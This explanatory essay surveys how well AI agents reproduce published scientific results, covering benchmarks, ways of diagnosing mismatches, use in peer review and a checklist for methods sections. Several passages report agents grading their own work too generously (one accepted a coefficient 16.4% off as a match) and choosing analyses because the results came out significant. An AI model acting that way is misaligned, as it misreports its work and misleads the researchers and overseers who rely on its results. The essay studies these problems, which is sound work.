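A machine-learning paper usually proposes a way of building or training a model and reports how well the model performs. To reproduce it, an agent has to build the model, often train it for hours on specialised processors, and test it. Training normally involves random choices, so even the original code may give a slightly different score each time. One paper in RECLAIM, the benchmark by Salunkhe and colleagues, reports an accuracy of 79.42% on satellite images. The agent has to come within a fixed tolerance of that figure with a model it has run itself.

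A matching score is weaker evidence of reproduction here than a matching coefficient, because quite different methods can perform equally well. *NatureBench* (2026) does not test reproduction, since it hides the published method and agents must devise their own. Claude Opus 4.7 still matched the published performance on 47.8% of its 90 tasks, which are drawn from scientific papers. For this reason, RECLAIM's grader also checks that the agent ran the right experiment.

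RECLAIM sorts 100 NeurIPS 2025 papers by what their authors released. For each paper, the team picked the least resource-intensive experiment that supports the main claim.

| Released by the authors | Papers | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Best agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code, data and trained model | 34 | 41% | 41% |
| Code and data | 33 | 27% | 27% |
| No code, but public data | 33 | 12% | 15% (Muse Spark 1.2) |

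All four agents did worst on re-implementation (the bottom row), where together they succeeded in 13 of 132 attempts. Each agent tried each paper only once, so the 15% represents five papers. Chance is unlikely to explain the drop from the top row to the bottom, but it could plausibly explain the drop from the top row to the middle.

The three rows also cover different papers, and those without code may be harder for other reasons. Kim, Wilf and colleagues (2026), in *From Reproduction to Replication*, avoid this problem by deleting functions from working code and asking agents to fill them in from the original paper's description. Performance fell quickly as they deleted more functions, which supports the view that having to write the code causes much of RECLAIM's decline.

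Failed attempts used on average only 29% of their allotted computing time, so running out of time doesn't seem to explain the low success rates. In 63 of the 400 attempts, the main problem was that the agent rewrote the method without checking any part of it against numbers in the paper. Most successful attempts ran the original main program, which isn't possible when there is no code.

The choice of models may matter more. Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of the cost, so 15% is not the best that agents could do in 2026. People have done much better at a similar task. In a 2019 project cited in the paper, Raff reproduced 162 of 255 machine-learning papers (64%) without using the authors' code. But those were different papers, and Raff made a sustained effort rather than a single attempt at each one.

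Hans and Bilionis (2026) report a far higher rate in *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers*. They gave GPT-5.4, in Codex, the source text of four papers, including the figures and results, but did not let it use the authors' code. Two of the papers train neural networks to obey the equations of physics, one finds equations that fit recorded data, and one estimates physical fields and their uncertainty.

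The workflow makes the agent list every claim it intends to reproduce, write down how it will judge each one, and then work through them one at a time. Separate checks reject a result unless the files show which program produced it and how that program follows the paper. If the agent stops early, a prepared message tells it to continue. The agent completed all 12 runs, three per paper, and each took between 1.2 and 13 hours. It marked all 158 targets as matched.

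The agent had chosen those targets and the rules for judging them, so 100% means that it finished its own list. The lists varied between runs. For one paper, the agent chose eight targets in each of two runs and 25 in the third. Hans and Bilionis therefore separately checked 13 numerical results, using the same thresholds in every run. Of the 39 comparisons, 37 passed. In one of the two failures, the agent had accepted a coefficient as a match although it was off by 16.4%, which exceeded the 10% threshold.

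A pass rate of 37 out of 39 is still impressive, but the four papers were favourable test cases. Three date from 2016 and 2017 and introduced methods that many people have since used and written code for, so GPT-5.4 had probably seen versions of them in training. Bilionis is also an author of the fourth. Falck and colleagues found that agents scored lower on more recent papers, which suggests the same workflow would do worse on new research.

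The best-known benchmark in machine learning is PaperBench (Starace et al., 2025). Agents try to reproduce 20 papers from a 2024 conference without the original code, and their work is graded with detailed rubrics that the papers' authors helped write. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), the best agent in early 2025 scored 27% on a subset of such papers, compared with 41% for people.

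That result is now mainly of historical interest. *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (2026) tested a system called AiScientist on the full benchmark, where it averaged 30.5% with one model and 33.7% with another. The best standard scaffolds in the same test scored about 10 or 11 points less. Those runs used a newer model as the grader and included all 20 papers, so the difference between 27% and 33.7% can't safely be treated as progress. Grading a full evaluation also costs about $832, which discourages people from repeating it with each new model.

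Related tests suggest that such scores go out of date quickly. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, the top result on MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions, rose from 17% in October 2024 to 64% by February 2026. RECLAIM and PaperBenchX are better guides to current agents than PaperBench's original scores, although RECLAIM leaves out the strongest models and PaperBenchX covers other sciences.

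### Comparing the fields

The table lists the best result in each test. For the eye-disease study, it covers only the runs that used the plan drafted from the paper.

| Field and source | Input | Target | Measure | Result | Model and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease: Dobbins and colleagues | Abstract, methods, chosen columns, newer data | 35 findings from five abstracts | Same true-or-false answer, or number within 1 | 53.2% per study, 71.4% of all findings | GPT-4o, 2024 |
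| Eye disease: Wu, Fu and colleagues | Original data and a plan drafted from the methods | One hazard ratio | Within 1% of the published value | 4 of 9 runs | Claude Sonnet 4.6, 2026 |
| Hip surgery: Ramadanov and colleagues | Data tables and a specified model | 23 pooled averages | Difference from a statistician's result | 13 within 15%, 10 more than 25% off | GPT-5, 2025 |
| Astrophysics: Ye and colleagues | Paper with results removed, and data | 111 tasks from 20 papers | Authors' tolerances | 22% | Claude Sonnet 4.5, 2025 |
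| Physics: Qiu and colleagues | Full paper | 30 papers | Weighted score, and share of tasks completed | 34%, and none completed | GPT-5.3-Codex, 2026 |
| Simulation in several sciences: Wu, Tu and colleagues | Full paper and specialised software | 93 papers | Rubric, and share above 90% | 59%, and 14% above 90% | GPT-6-Astra, 2026 |
| Machine learning, no code: Salunkhe and colleagues | Paper and public data | One result from each of 33 papers | Within tolerance, after an audit | 15% | Muse Spark 1.2, 2026 |
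| Scientific machine learning: Hans and Bilionis | Full paper, no code | 158 targets in 12 runs | Agent's own rules, and fixed thresholds | 100%, and 37 of 39 | GPT-5.4, 2026 |
| Machine learning: PaperBench | Paper, no code | Subset of 20 papers | Authors' rubrics | 27%, people 41% | Best agent of early 2025 |

Much of the variation in success rates comes from differences between the tests. PRBench and Hans and Bilionis both gave agents from the first half of 2026 a full computational paper and no code, but Hans and Bilionis report complete success and PRBench reports none. The two models are closely related, so a difference in ability is unlikely to explain the gap. More likely causes are the choice of papers, a workflow that kept the agent going, and who set the standard for success. Hans and Bilionis' agent could itself accept a coefficient that was 16.4% off, whereas physicists had fixed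 PRBench's criteria in advance.

Without the 22 true-or-false statements, GPT-4o's score on the Alzheimer's studies falls from 71% to 23% (three of 13), about the same as the best score in astrophysics. This removes the main reason for thinking that medicine is easier than astrophysics, though it doesn't show that the two fields are equally hard.

Some of the difference between physics and the social sciences seems to come from the tasks themselves. Kohler and colleagues also tested GPT-5.3-Codex in the Codex scaffold. Without seeing the published results, it placed more than half of the coefficients it produced within 1.96 standard errors of the originals. In PRBench, the same model and scaffold had the full text of each paper and scored 21% for accurate data. The two measures are not equivalent, and the standard-error test is generous. But the agent did badly on the physics test despite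 having more information, as one would expect if solving equations from scratch is harder than fitting a regression to an existing data file.

Randomness in training makes reproduction particularly difficult in machine learning. In RECLAIM, 76 attempts ran a faithful version of the experiment but missed the target, and Salunkhe and colleagues cannot tell how many failed because of the agent and how many because of chance or different hardware. This uncertainty rarely arises with a regression on a fixed dataset. In medicine, the particular problem is access to the original data, because registers change and few researchers keep the old versions. A better language model would not solve this, since REPEAT's human analysts had the same trouble when a database company revised its records.

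## Finding out why a reproduction does not match

A score shows how far a reproduction is from the published result, but not why. Suppose an agent re-implements the breakfast study and gets −1.27 instead of −1.20. There are at least six possible causes:

| Cause | How it could happen in the breakfast study | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent made a mistake | The methods description says to drop pupils without a recorded income, but the agent gives them the average | Compare the agent's script with the description |
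| The summary of the methods is faulty | The paper gives the rule, but the model that summarised it left the rule out | Compare the summary with the paper |
| The paper omits or contradicts what the code did | The authors' script drops these pupils, but the paper doesn't mention it | Compare the paper with the authors' script |
| Data are missing | The authors did not deposit one school's records | Compare the deposited files with those the script loads |
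| The original is wrong | The authors' output was −1.27, and someone mistyped it | Rerun the authors' code and check it for bugs |
| The run was unlucky | The agent usually drops these pupils, but did not this time | Run the agent again |

An error in the original paper is a realistic possibility. *There must be an error here!* (Ferman and Finamor, 2025) points out that coding errors are relatively common even in published research. Rerunning the original code will expose a mistyped number, but if a bug in the code produced the published number, the rerun will reproduce it.

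### Running the agent again

The easiest check is to repeat the reproduction. When Kohler and colleagues had two agents reproduce 20 papers three times each, the best and worst grades differed by at most one step for more than 80% of tables. But individual coefficients often differed between runs by more than 1.96 times the original standard error.

These findings are compatible because each grade covers a wide range of values, so a precisely estimated coefficient can move by several standard errors and keep its grade. A table's grade also averages many cells, so it can stay the same when one coefficient gets worse and another improves. The stability figure excludes F grades, so a table that an agent filled in once and left blank the next time need not count as unstable.

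Every run used the same data, so the runs must have analysed it differently. Anyone investigating a mismatch should therefore first check whether it recurs in another run.

Some differences come from details that few people would think to specify. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) reports that models gave different results even with the same prompt and settings. One source of variation was how the code sorted tied records. If a pupil has two entries with the same date and the script keeps the first, the sorting method determines which entry stays. The study covered only one task, and its models could not run and revise their code, so agents may vary more or less.

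Repeating the run can identify bad luck, but it can't distinguish between the other causes. If ten runs all give −1.27, any of the other five causes is still possible. If half of them give −1.20, comparing the scripts can show what differs. The difference comes from a gap in the description if the description allows both versions, or from a mistake in some of the runs if it allows only one.

The amount of variation also depends on the study. Holtdirk and colleagues compared the range of estimates from their five runs with the range from human analysts of the same study, and found a broadly similar pattern. This suggests that agents vary partly for the same reason people do, which is that some questions leave more room for choice.

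*Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026) similarly compares human and agent analyses of a well-known question, whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. The answer was yes in 76% of the human analyses and 86% of the agents'. The agents' conclusions formed two tight clusters, a moderate yes and a weak no, while the human conclusions were more evenly spread. Such clusters could arise if one or two choices in the analysis largely determine the answer. If so, comparing a script from each cluster might reveal those choices.

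### Comparing different agents

Running a second agent is a slightly better check than running the same one again. Kohler and colleagues found that two agents' grades for the same paper agreed more often than expected by chance, especially when the same company developed both agents. Performance still varied considerably between agents.

Two agents with the same grade may have different results, since both can earn a D by making different mistakes. Agents with identical numbers can also be wrong together, because all seven worked from the same methods description and an error in it would have affected each of them. Their models had also learned from much of the same text and code, so they could share a habit that the original researchers did not have. In the study of anti-corruption punishments, none of the seven used the original mediation procedure.

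If several agents agree with each other but not with the paper, bad luck and an isolated slip are unlikely explanations. The remaining explanations are a faulty description, a habit the models share, missing data, an omission in the paper and an error in the original analysis. Using models from different companies, as *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* recommends, makes a shared habit less likely but doesn't help rule out the other four.

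### Tracing the difference in the code

Kohler and colleagues also looked directly for the causes of mismatches. Once an agent had finished, they gave GPT-5.4 the agent's scripts, the original study's replication package and a list of the cells that did not match. For each table graded below B, GPT-5.4 located the relevant lines in both sets of code and described each distinct difference, such as a wrong sample restriction.

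GPT-5.4 then checked where the information had been lost. It compared the authors' code with the paper, the paper with the methods description, and the description with the agent's script. For each pair, it decided whether the two were consistent, contradicted each other, or differed because one omitted something. It also checked for missing data, but did not count a file as missing if the agent could have built it from other files in the package.

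In the breakfast study, the authors' script drops the 126 pupils without a recorded income, but the paper doesn't mention this rule. Tracing the difference in results would therefore lead to the label "original error". The label would be "extractor error" if the paper stated the rule but the description left it out, and "agent error" if the description included the rule but the agent ignored it.

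More than three-quarters of the differences had an identifiable source. Errors in the original work were the most common, followed by agent errors. In a subset of ten papers, GPT-5.4 attributed 32.6% of 334 differences to the agents. This share ranged from 16.0% for GPT-5.4 in OpenCode to 50.0% for the same model in mini-SWE-agent.

The term "original error" covers both papers that omit a detail and papers that describe something other than what the code does. In the second case, the paper could be right and the code wrong, for example if the script drops a school by accident. The tracing uses the authors' code as the standard, so it does not distinguish an error in the paper from an error in the code.

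### How reliable the labels are

To check the tracing, the team audited all 53 differences that GPT-5.4 had found in six tables from four short papers. They confirmed 49 as meaningful. For these, they also judged whether GPT-5.4 had identified the right cause:

| Cause according to GPT-5.4 | Differences | Correct | Unsure | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent error | 13 | 11 | 0 | 2 |
| Original error | 29 | 19 | 8 | 2 |
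| Extractor error | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Other or unknown | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 49 | 33 | 10 | 6 |

GPT-5.4 was much better at finding differences than at explaining them. It correctly classified the type of difference in 47 of the 49 cases, but only 33 of its labels for the cause were confirmed. People also found the causes difficult. When a second person checked 27 of the differences, both reviewers considered all 27 meaningful but gave the same verdict on the cause for only 13. Much of the disagreement arose because one of them chose "unsure" more often.

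In the audit, 19 errors were confirmed in the original papers and 11 in the agents' work. Another ten differences were labelled as original errors but not confirmed. If the agents caused all ten, they would account for 21 errors and the papers for 19, which weakens the claim that papers are mostly at fault. The audit is also too small, and its papers too deliberately chosen, to correct the figures for the full sample.

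The results also depend on the judge. When Claude Opus 4.6 assigned causes to the same 334 differences, the share attributed to the agents rose from 32.6% to 44.6%. Papers would then be the largest cause only if missing data, faulty descriptions and unknown causes together accounted for less than 10.8 of the remaining 55.4 percentage points.

The claim is better supported for the strongest agents, because both judges attributed roughly four-fifths of their remaining differences to something other than the agent. The two judges attributed 16% and 20% of the differences to the agent for GPT-5.4 in OpenCode, and about 23% and 21% for Claude Code.

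Even that result depends on what counts as an agent error. Under the judge's instructions, an agent's reasonable choice about an unspecified detail is not an error. This is fair to an agent that cannot see the paper, but it means that a difference caused by a wrong guess can be attributed to the paper even when an expert would have known the answer or the data file contained a clue. A stricter standard would attribute more of the differences to the agents.

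Similar failures can also receive different labels. In the mediation study, GPT-5.4 classified Claude Code's simpler method as an agent error because it contradicted the paper's description, but attributed several other agents' simpler methods to an omission in the paper. The agents' methods were not identical, so the labels may be defensible, but they show how much a label depends on the way GPT-5.4 describes a difference.

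The tracing instructions also do not require GPT-5.4 to test its explanation. In the breakfast study, an analyst could change the agent's script to drop the 126 pupils and run it again. If the coefficient moved from −1.27 to −1.20, the treatment of missing incomes would explain the mismatch, but if it moved only to −1.25, there would be another cause to find.

Tables that score well are not traced at all, so two mistakes that cancel each other out would go unnoticed.

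Tracing the cause of a mismatch also requires the authors' code, which the agents were not allowed to see. Investigators can read it once the agents have finished, because it can no longer affect the test. If no code is available, they can compare only the paper, the description and the agent's script. That comparison can reveal an error in the description or a mistake by the agent, but not how the authors carried out steps that the paper does not describe.

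### Trying every reading of the text

Without the authors' code, an investigator can list the choices that the paper leaves open, run every combination and see how much the result changes. With two open choices in the breakfast study, the results might look like this:

| Absences counted | Pupils without a recorded income | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised and unauthorised | Dropped | −1.20 |
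| Authorised and unauthorised | Given the average income | −1.27 |
| Unauthorised only | Dropped | −0.70 |
| Unauthorised only | Given the average income | −0.74 |

The definition of absence matters far more here than the treatment of missing incomes. If the published coefficient were −2.00, none of these readings would explain it. The investigator would then have to look for another gap in the text, a difference in the data, a mistake in the new code or an error in the original.

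*Reconstructing Implicit Scientific Knowledge* (Wang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) used this approach in astronomy. Its agents worked from published papers and public data, with separate roles for reading, planning, coding and checking. The team started with one paper from *The Astrophysical Journal* and later added 13 from *Nature*.

Two different models examined each *Nature* paper, their findings were reconciled in a separate step, and a human expert reviewed the remaining problems. In 11 of the 13 papers, the public materials had at least one ambiguity that left more than one possible way to calculate the published number.

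The team counted a paper among the 11 if it left even one choice open, and did not measure how much each choice would change the result, so these papers may still be reproducible. The ambiguities included a missing software version, unspecified settings for a fitting program and, in a cosmology paper, three different counts of simulations (330, 1,000 and 200).

Some apparent problems may also have come from reading the papers by computer. One particle count appeared as "1,0243", which could be 1024³ with its superscript formatting lost. Wang, Qi and colleagues warn that these observations are not claims of error and need checking against the original articles.

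The team studied the *Astrophysical Journal* paper, "The Poor Old Heart of the Milky Way" (Rix et al., 2022), in more depth. It showed that stars with few heavy elements are concentrated towards the centre of the galaxy. The agents reproduced this general result in every attempt, but they did not reproduce the numbers. Following the stated method gave them nearly 30,000 stars, compared with about 18,000 to 20,000 in the published analysis. They also failed to match the published figure for how widely the stars are spread around the centre, about 2.7 kiloparsecs (8,800 light-years).

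Wang, Qi and colleagues identified three choices that the paper left open: which of three definitions of the sample to use, whether to leave out the area of sky near the plane of the galaxy, and whether to correct a small bias in the measurements from the Gaia space telescope. This gave 3 × 2 × 2, or 12, analysis paths, which the team fixed before running any of them.

All 12 ran successfully, with results from 2.16 to 3.53 kiloparsecs. Only one came close to the published figure, at about 2.70. It combined one particular sample definition with the whole sky and the correction for the telescope's bias.

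The correction matters most for distant stars. Astronomers measure distance using parallax, the slight apparent shift of a star against the background as the Earth orbits the Sun. The shift is smaller for more distant stars. In the simplest conversion, distance in kiloparsecs is 1 divided by parallax in milliarcseconds. A parallax of 0.125 gives 8 kiloparsecs, roughly the distance to the centre of the galaxy. Adding the correction of 0.02 gives 1/0.145, or 6.9 kiloparsecs. For a star 1 kiloparsec away, the same correction reduces the distance by only 2%.

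Rix and colleagues gave the value of 0.02 in their paper. The agents had read it, but did not connect it to the calculation of the stars' spread until the 12 results showed how much difference it made. Whether the mismatch came from a mistake by the agents or a gap in the text is partly a matter of judgement. An experienced astronomer might have made the connection, but the paper didn't list the correction as a step in that calculation.

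Six of the 12 paths used the correction, and five of those still missed the published value. Matching it also required the right sample and area of sky.

### What a match or a mismatch can prove

The matching path may not be the one that Rix and colleagues followed, because with 12 results, one could easily match by chance. If the results were evenly spaced between 2.16 and 3.53, they would be about 0.125 apart, and any published value in that range would be within about 0.06 of one of them, or roughly 2% of 2.7. The test would be stronger if the same path also had to match a second published value, such as the number of stars, but the team could not work out how the paper had arrived at that number.

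Wang, Qi and colleagues state that they did not use the published value to choose the paths or decide when to stop. However, they had already tried to reproduce the figure, so they knew the target when they designed the experiment. Their preprint also has unfilled placeholders for the models' names, versions and settings, the dates, and the number of runs per paper. Without these details, readers cannot tell how thorough the agents' attempts were or whether a current model would have found the correction sooner.

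A list of paths can also be incomplete. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) contrasts two ways to study such choices. Miao and colleagues fixed seven kinds of choice in advance, while Bertran and colleagues gave agents more freedom and then classified what the agents did. About a third of the 1,120 items that Bertran and colleagues recovered did not fit their classification, and a fixed list could miss choices like these. But longer lists are harder to test in full, because ten choices with two options each produce 1,024 combinations.

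Some options deserve more weight than others. *ForkSCOPE* proposes checking the evidence and reasoning for each option separately, instead of giving a whole script a single pass or fail. For Rix and colleagues' paper, this would favour the paths that include the correction, because the text supports it.

An agent that can see the published result might also choose an analysis because it reproduces that result. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) describes a test for a related problem, where an agent chooses an analysis because the result is statistically significant. The test resets the agent and runs it again on many random subsets of the data. If the results don't influence its choice, the agent should choose a given analysis about as often when that analysis gives a favourable result as when it doesn't.

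On the immigration data Brady and Finnigan studied, GPT-6-Luna was 2.42 times as likely to choose its analysis again when the result was significant, even though it had explicitly tried to limit its search. On minimum-wage data, Claude Sonnet 5.5 consistently chose the same specification. These tasks were open-ended, but a similar test could show whether an agent re-implementing a paper chooses its specification to match a published number, though it would require many more runs per paper.

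For now, a match is weak evidence that the agent followed the original method, particularly if it tried several versions. A mismatch is also weak evidence of an error. In the astronomy case, an analyst could have applied the correction, chosen a plausible sample and written correct code, and still missed the published figure.

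## Using reproductions in peer review and writing methods that can be rerun

A mismatch between a re-implementation and a reported result is weak evidence of an error, but it could still help a journal decide which submissions a person should check. How much it helps depends on how many submissions have serious errors, how many of those the agent flags, and how often it flags a sound paper.

### Screening 100 submissions

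Suppose a journal receives 100 quantitative submissions, and ten contain an error that changes a main result. An agent re-implements each analysis from the paper's description and data, and flags the paper if its own result is too far from the reported one. Assume it flags 80% of the papers with such an error and 20% of the others, rates invented for this example.

The agent then flags eight of the ten faulty papers and 18 of the 90 sound ones, so only eight of the 26 flags (31%) are correct. Two of the 74 papers it passes have serious errors, so a pass lowers the chance of a serious error from 10% to about 3%.

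The picture changes a good deal with other assumptions, even if the agent still catches 80% of the faulty papers:

| Papers with a serious error | False-alarm rate | Real flags | Sound papers questioned | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 8 | 4 or 5 | 64% |
| 10 | 20% | 8 | 18 | 31% |
| 10 | 37% | 8 | 33 | 19% |
| 25 | 20% | 20 | 15 | 57% |

Ten in 100 is in line with one recent estimate. Cowen (2026), in *AIs vs. humans in economics papers*, quotes an article in *The Economist* about 100 papers accepted by the top five economics journals in 2026. Refine, a research-verification company, ran several AI models on the papers, and a person checked the results for serious errors. This turned up 4,158 issues, about 42 per paper, but only one paper in ten had a grave error. These papers had already been through peer review, so new submissions may well be worse.

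The 37% false-alarm rate comes from the system with the best paper grades in Kohler and colleagues' test, which averaged an A or B on about 63% of papers. Every paper in the test was reproducible with its authors' code, so an editor who questioned every paper with a lower grade would have wrongly questioned the other 37%.

Flagging a paper for any mismatch would be unworkable. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Automated Computational Reproducibility Checks* (2026) tested agents on 16 articles that had passed a human reproducibility check at *Psychological Science*. The agents had to match groups of related values, about 48 groups per article. Without the authors' code, Claude Opus 4.6 matched 41% of the groups and GPT-5.5 matched 40%, although both could see the published results in the manuscript. A journal using this rule would probably have flagged all 16 articles. It would do better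 to pick one or two main results per paper and set a tolerance in advance.

Whether a flag is false also depends on how the editor uses it. Suppose the breakfast paper doesn't mention the 126 dropped pupils, and an agent gets −1.27 instead of the published −1.20. The flag correctly points to a gap in the methods description, so the editor can fairly ask how the researcher handled missing incomes. But the flag is wrong about the coefficient, and the editor has no grounds for suggesting that −1.20 is an error.

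A second agent could reduce false alarms. If it had the same error rates as the first and its mistakes were unrelated, the two would agree on about six real flags and four false ones. But two agents often misread the same vague sentence. If the second agent also flagged half of the 18 sound papers that the first had flagged, they would agree on nine false flags and about six real ones.

### Human teams with and without ChatGPT

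Someone still has to find out what caused each flag. In *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI helps people check papers. At seven events in 2024, they randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams. Human-only teams could not use AI, while AI-assisted teams could use ChatGPT as they liked. AI-led teams had to do everything through ChatGPT, without reading the article or looking at the data and code themselves.

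Each team had seven hours to reproduce a few results from a social-science article, look for coding errors and propose two robustness checks. Every team received the authors' code, so the first task was to rerun the analysis rather than re-implement it. The organisers had already confirmed that the results were reproducible.

| | Human-only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 33 | 35 | 35 |
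| Reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Average time to reproduce them | 82 minutes | 93 minutes | 180 minutes |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Proposed at least one good robustness check | 100% | 100% | 83% |

For peer review, the row on major errors matters most. Major errors are those that could affect the claim, such as a mistake in building the outcome variable. AI-assisted teams found fewer than half as many of them as human-only teams did. People with ChatGPT may have read the code less closely, but the experiment did not test that explanation. The average team across all three groups missed about 85% of the known errors. The study found no evidence that using ChatGPT led teams to report more false errors.

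The teams used GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since replaced with much stronger models, so the 37% figure is a poor guide to current agents. ChatGPT's built-in tool also ran Python, while the participants worked on R and Stata packages. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues call 37% a lower bound, and Claude Code has since done far better on SocSci-Repro-Bench, where agents also had the code. AI-assisted teams may still be worse at detecting errors with current agents if the weakness comes from how people divide work with a tool, but it would take a new experiment to find out.

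AI systems have become better at finding errors. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) reports that the best detection rate for errors in policy evaluation papers rose from about 30% in early 2025 to 99% in July 2026. The 99% applies to papers tested with a single error. Detection was worse when a paper had several, and the systems' confidence scores were too unreliable to show which papers a person could skip. An editor would also need to know the rate of false alarms, which the detection rate does not measure.

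### Discrepancies in 3,460 economics articles

Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026) ran the largest automated check so far, on 4,452 replication packages from five leading economics journals, in *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*. The workflow had each article's original code as well as its data. It tried to reproduce the original calculations and compared the output with the published findings. It flagged discrepancies between the two, in the article or its online appendix, for 3,460 articles, or 78%.

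This doesn't mean that 78% of the articles are wrong. An article and its appendix can contain hundreds of numbers, and a mismatch in a minor appendix table is enough to put the article in the count. The cause could be a typing error, an outdated package, a change in software or a mistake by the workflow. Schwartz and colleagues state that the workflow does not aim to evaluate articles, and they were still running calculations, especially for the appendices, when they released these figures. (Schwartz worked on the project as a contractor for Anthropic, which does not endorse the results.)

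If this rate and the one-in-ten estimate for grave errors applied to the same 100 papers, an editor would have 78 flagged papers, and at most ten of them would contain a grave error. A list of discrepancies is therefore of little use until someone sorts them by severity.

The workflow also tested how much results depended on small parts of the data. In 963 of 1,908 articles, removing a single unit changed a reported estimate by more than 100%. An estimate near zero can easily change that much without affecting the conclusion. The test also checks robustness, so a large change does not show that the published number was miscalculated.

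### Cost, coverage and early checks

The strongest argument for automated checks is that manual checks are expensive. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues cite an average cost of about $365 to reproduce one study at ten top economics journals, and about $750 per article for the American Economic Association's data checks. At those prices, checking 100 submissions by hand would cost between $36,500 and $75,000.

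Holtdirk and colleagues capped model fees at $25 per study. Screening all 100 papers at that price and checking only the 26 flagged ones by hand would cost about $12,000 to $22,000 and would miss two faulty papers. The actual saving would probably be smaller, because tracing a mismatch can take longer than rerunning a script.

Automated checks could cover papers that nobody would otherwise examine. Brodeur and Barbarioli argue in *The Replication Engine* that manual checks cannot keep up with the 3 million papers published each year. Kubota and colleagues point to an incentive problem: everyone benefits from verification, but the person who does it bears the burden and gets little professional credit. Automation reduces that burden, but it doesn't address the lack of credit.

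Re-implementation is most promising before submission. An author whose agent returns −1.27 can open the original script, see that it drops 126 pupils and add the exclusion to the paper. A false alarm takes some time to resolve but damages no one's reputation. Authors can also correct a real error before others build on it.

Revision is the next best time to attempt a reproduction. Brodeur and colleagues recommend that journals request the replication package then, because the problems they found at *Psychological Science* were in papers it had already published. A reviewer could use a re-implementation to ask more specific questions, such as whether "days absent" includes unauthorised absences.

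### Gaming, specification searches and false accusations

Holtdirk and colleagues warn that authors may start writing papers to pass the screen instead of improving the analysis. If the screen is re-implementation, some of this would be welcome, since the simplest way to pass is to describe the specification fully. But an author might also avoid an unusual method that suits the data because agents tend to guess the conventional one. And a poor statistical model can pass as easily as a good one if the paper describes it clearly. Editors can reduce these problems by treating a pass as evidence about the description and leaving reviewers to judge the analysis.

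They also worry that the same tools make it easier to search for a desired result. A researcher can have an agent run hundreds of specifications in an afternoon and report the one that works. The published methods could then fully describe the reported analysis, and the result could be reproducible, without any mention of the search.

*An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, proposes logging the whole search and then testing the chosen method on data held back until the search is over. A method that did well only by chance should do worse on the held-back data. This test works well for forecasts, the paper's own example, because the true values eventually become known. It is less decisive for the breakfast coefficient because nobody ever observes its true value. The log helps only if the researcher did all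 the searching inside the logged system.

Preregistering an analysis plan is an older safeguard, but researchers often depart from their plans. Brodeur and colleagues found deviations in 42 of 50 preregistered articles, and 17 of those articles disclosed none of their deviations. Fewer than half of the plans covered data cleaning, a step where many re-implementations go wrong.

AI audits can wrongly report errors in sound papers. *In defense of astrophysics* (Durrett, 2026) examines an audit that used Claude Opus 5.5 and reported 872 major errors in published astrophysics papers. The astrophysicist Paul Torrey looked at a few of the papers and found that some of the mistakes were the AI's. One supposed error was a statement that simulations of galaxies matched observations. Torrey thought the wording was perhaps generous but supported by evidence, even though he had co-written a paper that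 criticised the claim. A few cases can't show how many of the 872 are false, but they do show that experts should check such a list before anyone publishes it.

Kelkar (2026), in *The future of replications and peer review in the age of AI*, describes an anonymous post which reported that AI agents had found problems in the work of the economists Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman. The post did not share the data or code behind the audit, and Zucman called the promotion of the post a hit job. Kelkar argues that AI-driven review will reduce public trust in research unless the organisation of scientific publishing changes.

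One reply is to hold audits to the same standard as the papers. An auditor should share the agent's code and let the authors respond before making an accusation public. A journal has an advantage over a website here because it can do this confidentially during review. A person still has to judge the response, because automated tracing is better at finding differences between two analyses than at deciding who caused them.

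### A checklist for methods sections

Many of the failed re-implementations came from details that would take one sentence to report:

| What to report | What went wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The exact data file and its version | Agents in Kohler and colleagues' test picked the wrong one of several similar files |
| Every exclusion, with the number of observations left | The sample size was off in most of the failed finance reproductions where it could be compared |
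| Codes for missing answers, and their treatment | A makeshift rule in Kubota and colleagues' prototype cut a regression from 756 people to 37 |
| The meaning of category codes | Claude Code took 100 to mean Democrats when the code was 200 |
| Units and transformations | Agents mixed up dollars and cents |
| The formula for any modified measure | The REPEAT analysts could not rebuild a "modified" illness score |
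| The exact estimator and test statistic | Claude Code reported the wrong type of F-statistic |
| Controls and standard errors, checked against the script | Text and code disagreed on these in some articles that Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues used |
| Each correction, and the calculations it applies to | Agents read about a telescope correction but did not apply it to the stars' spread |
| Software, version and command | Agents without the original software wrote substitutes that worked differently |

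A methods section that follows the list need not be long. The breakfast paper's original paragraph has 46 words. This version has about 60 more:

> We use version 3 of the education authority's 2024–25 file on 2,000 pupils at forty primary schools, and assign each pupil to the school attended in September. The outcome is days absent, authorised and unauthorised. The breakfast indicator is 1 for the twenty schools that offered free breakfasts at any point in the school year. We drop 126 pupils with no recorded income, which leaves 1,874. We fit an ordinary least squares regression with controls for age in whole years on 1 September, sex and annual household income in thousands. We cluster standard errors by school with Stata 18's regress command and its default small-sample correction.

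An author could test the paragraph by giving it to an agent along with the data and a blank results table. For a paper with dozens of regressions, the full list would be too long for the main text and would belong in an appendix.

Depositing the code settles most of these points with less effort. In the test with 16 psychology articles, adding the authors' code raised the share of matched groups from about 40% to 70% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 73% for GPT-5.5. There is no comparable evidence for any checklist. An author who has time for only one should deposit the code. An archive that keeps permanent versions is preferable, because Brodeur and colleagues' teams found packages that appeared to have changed after publication.

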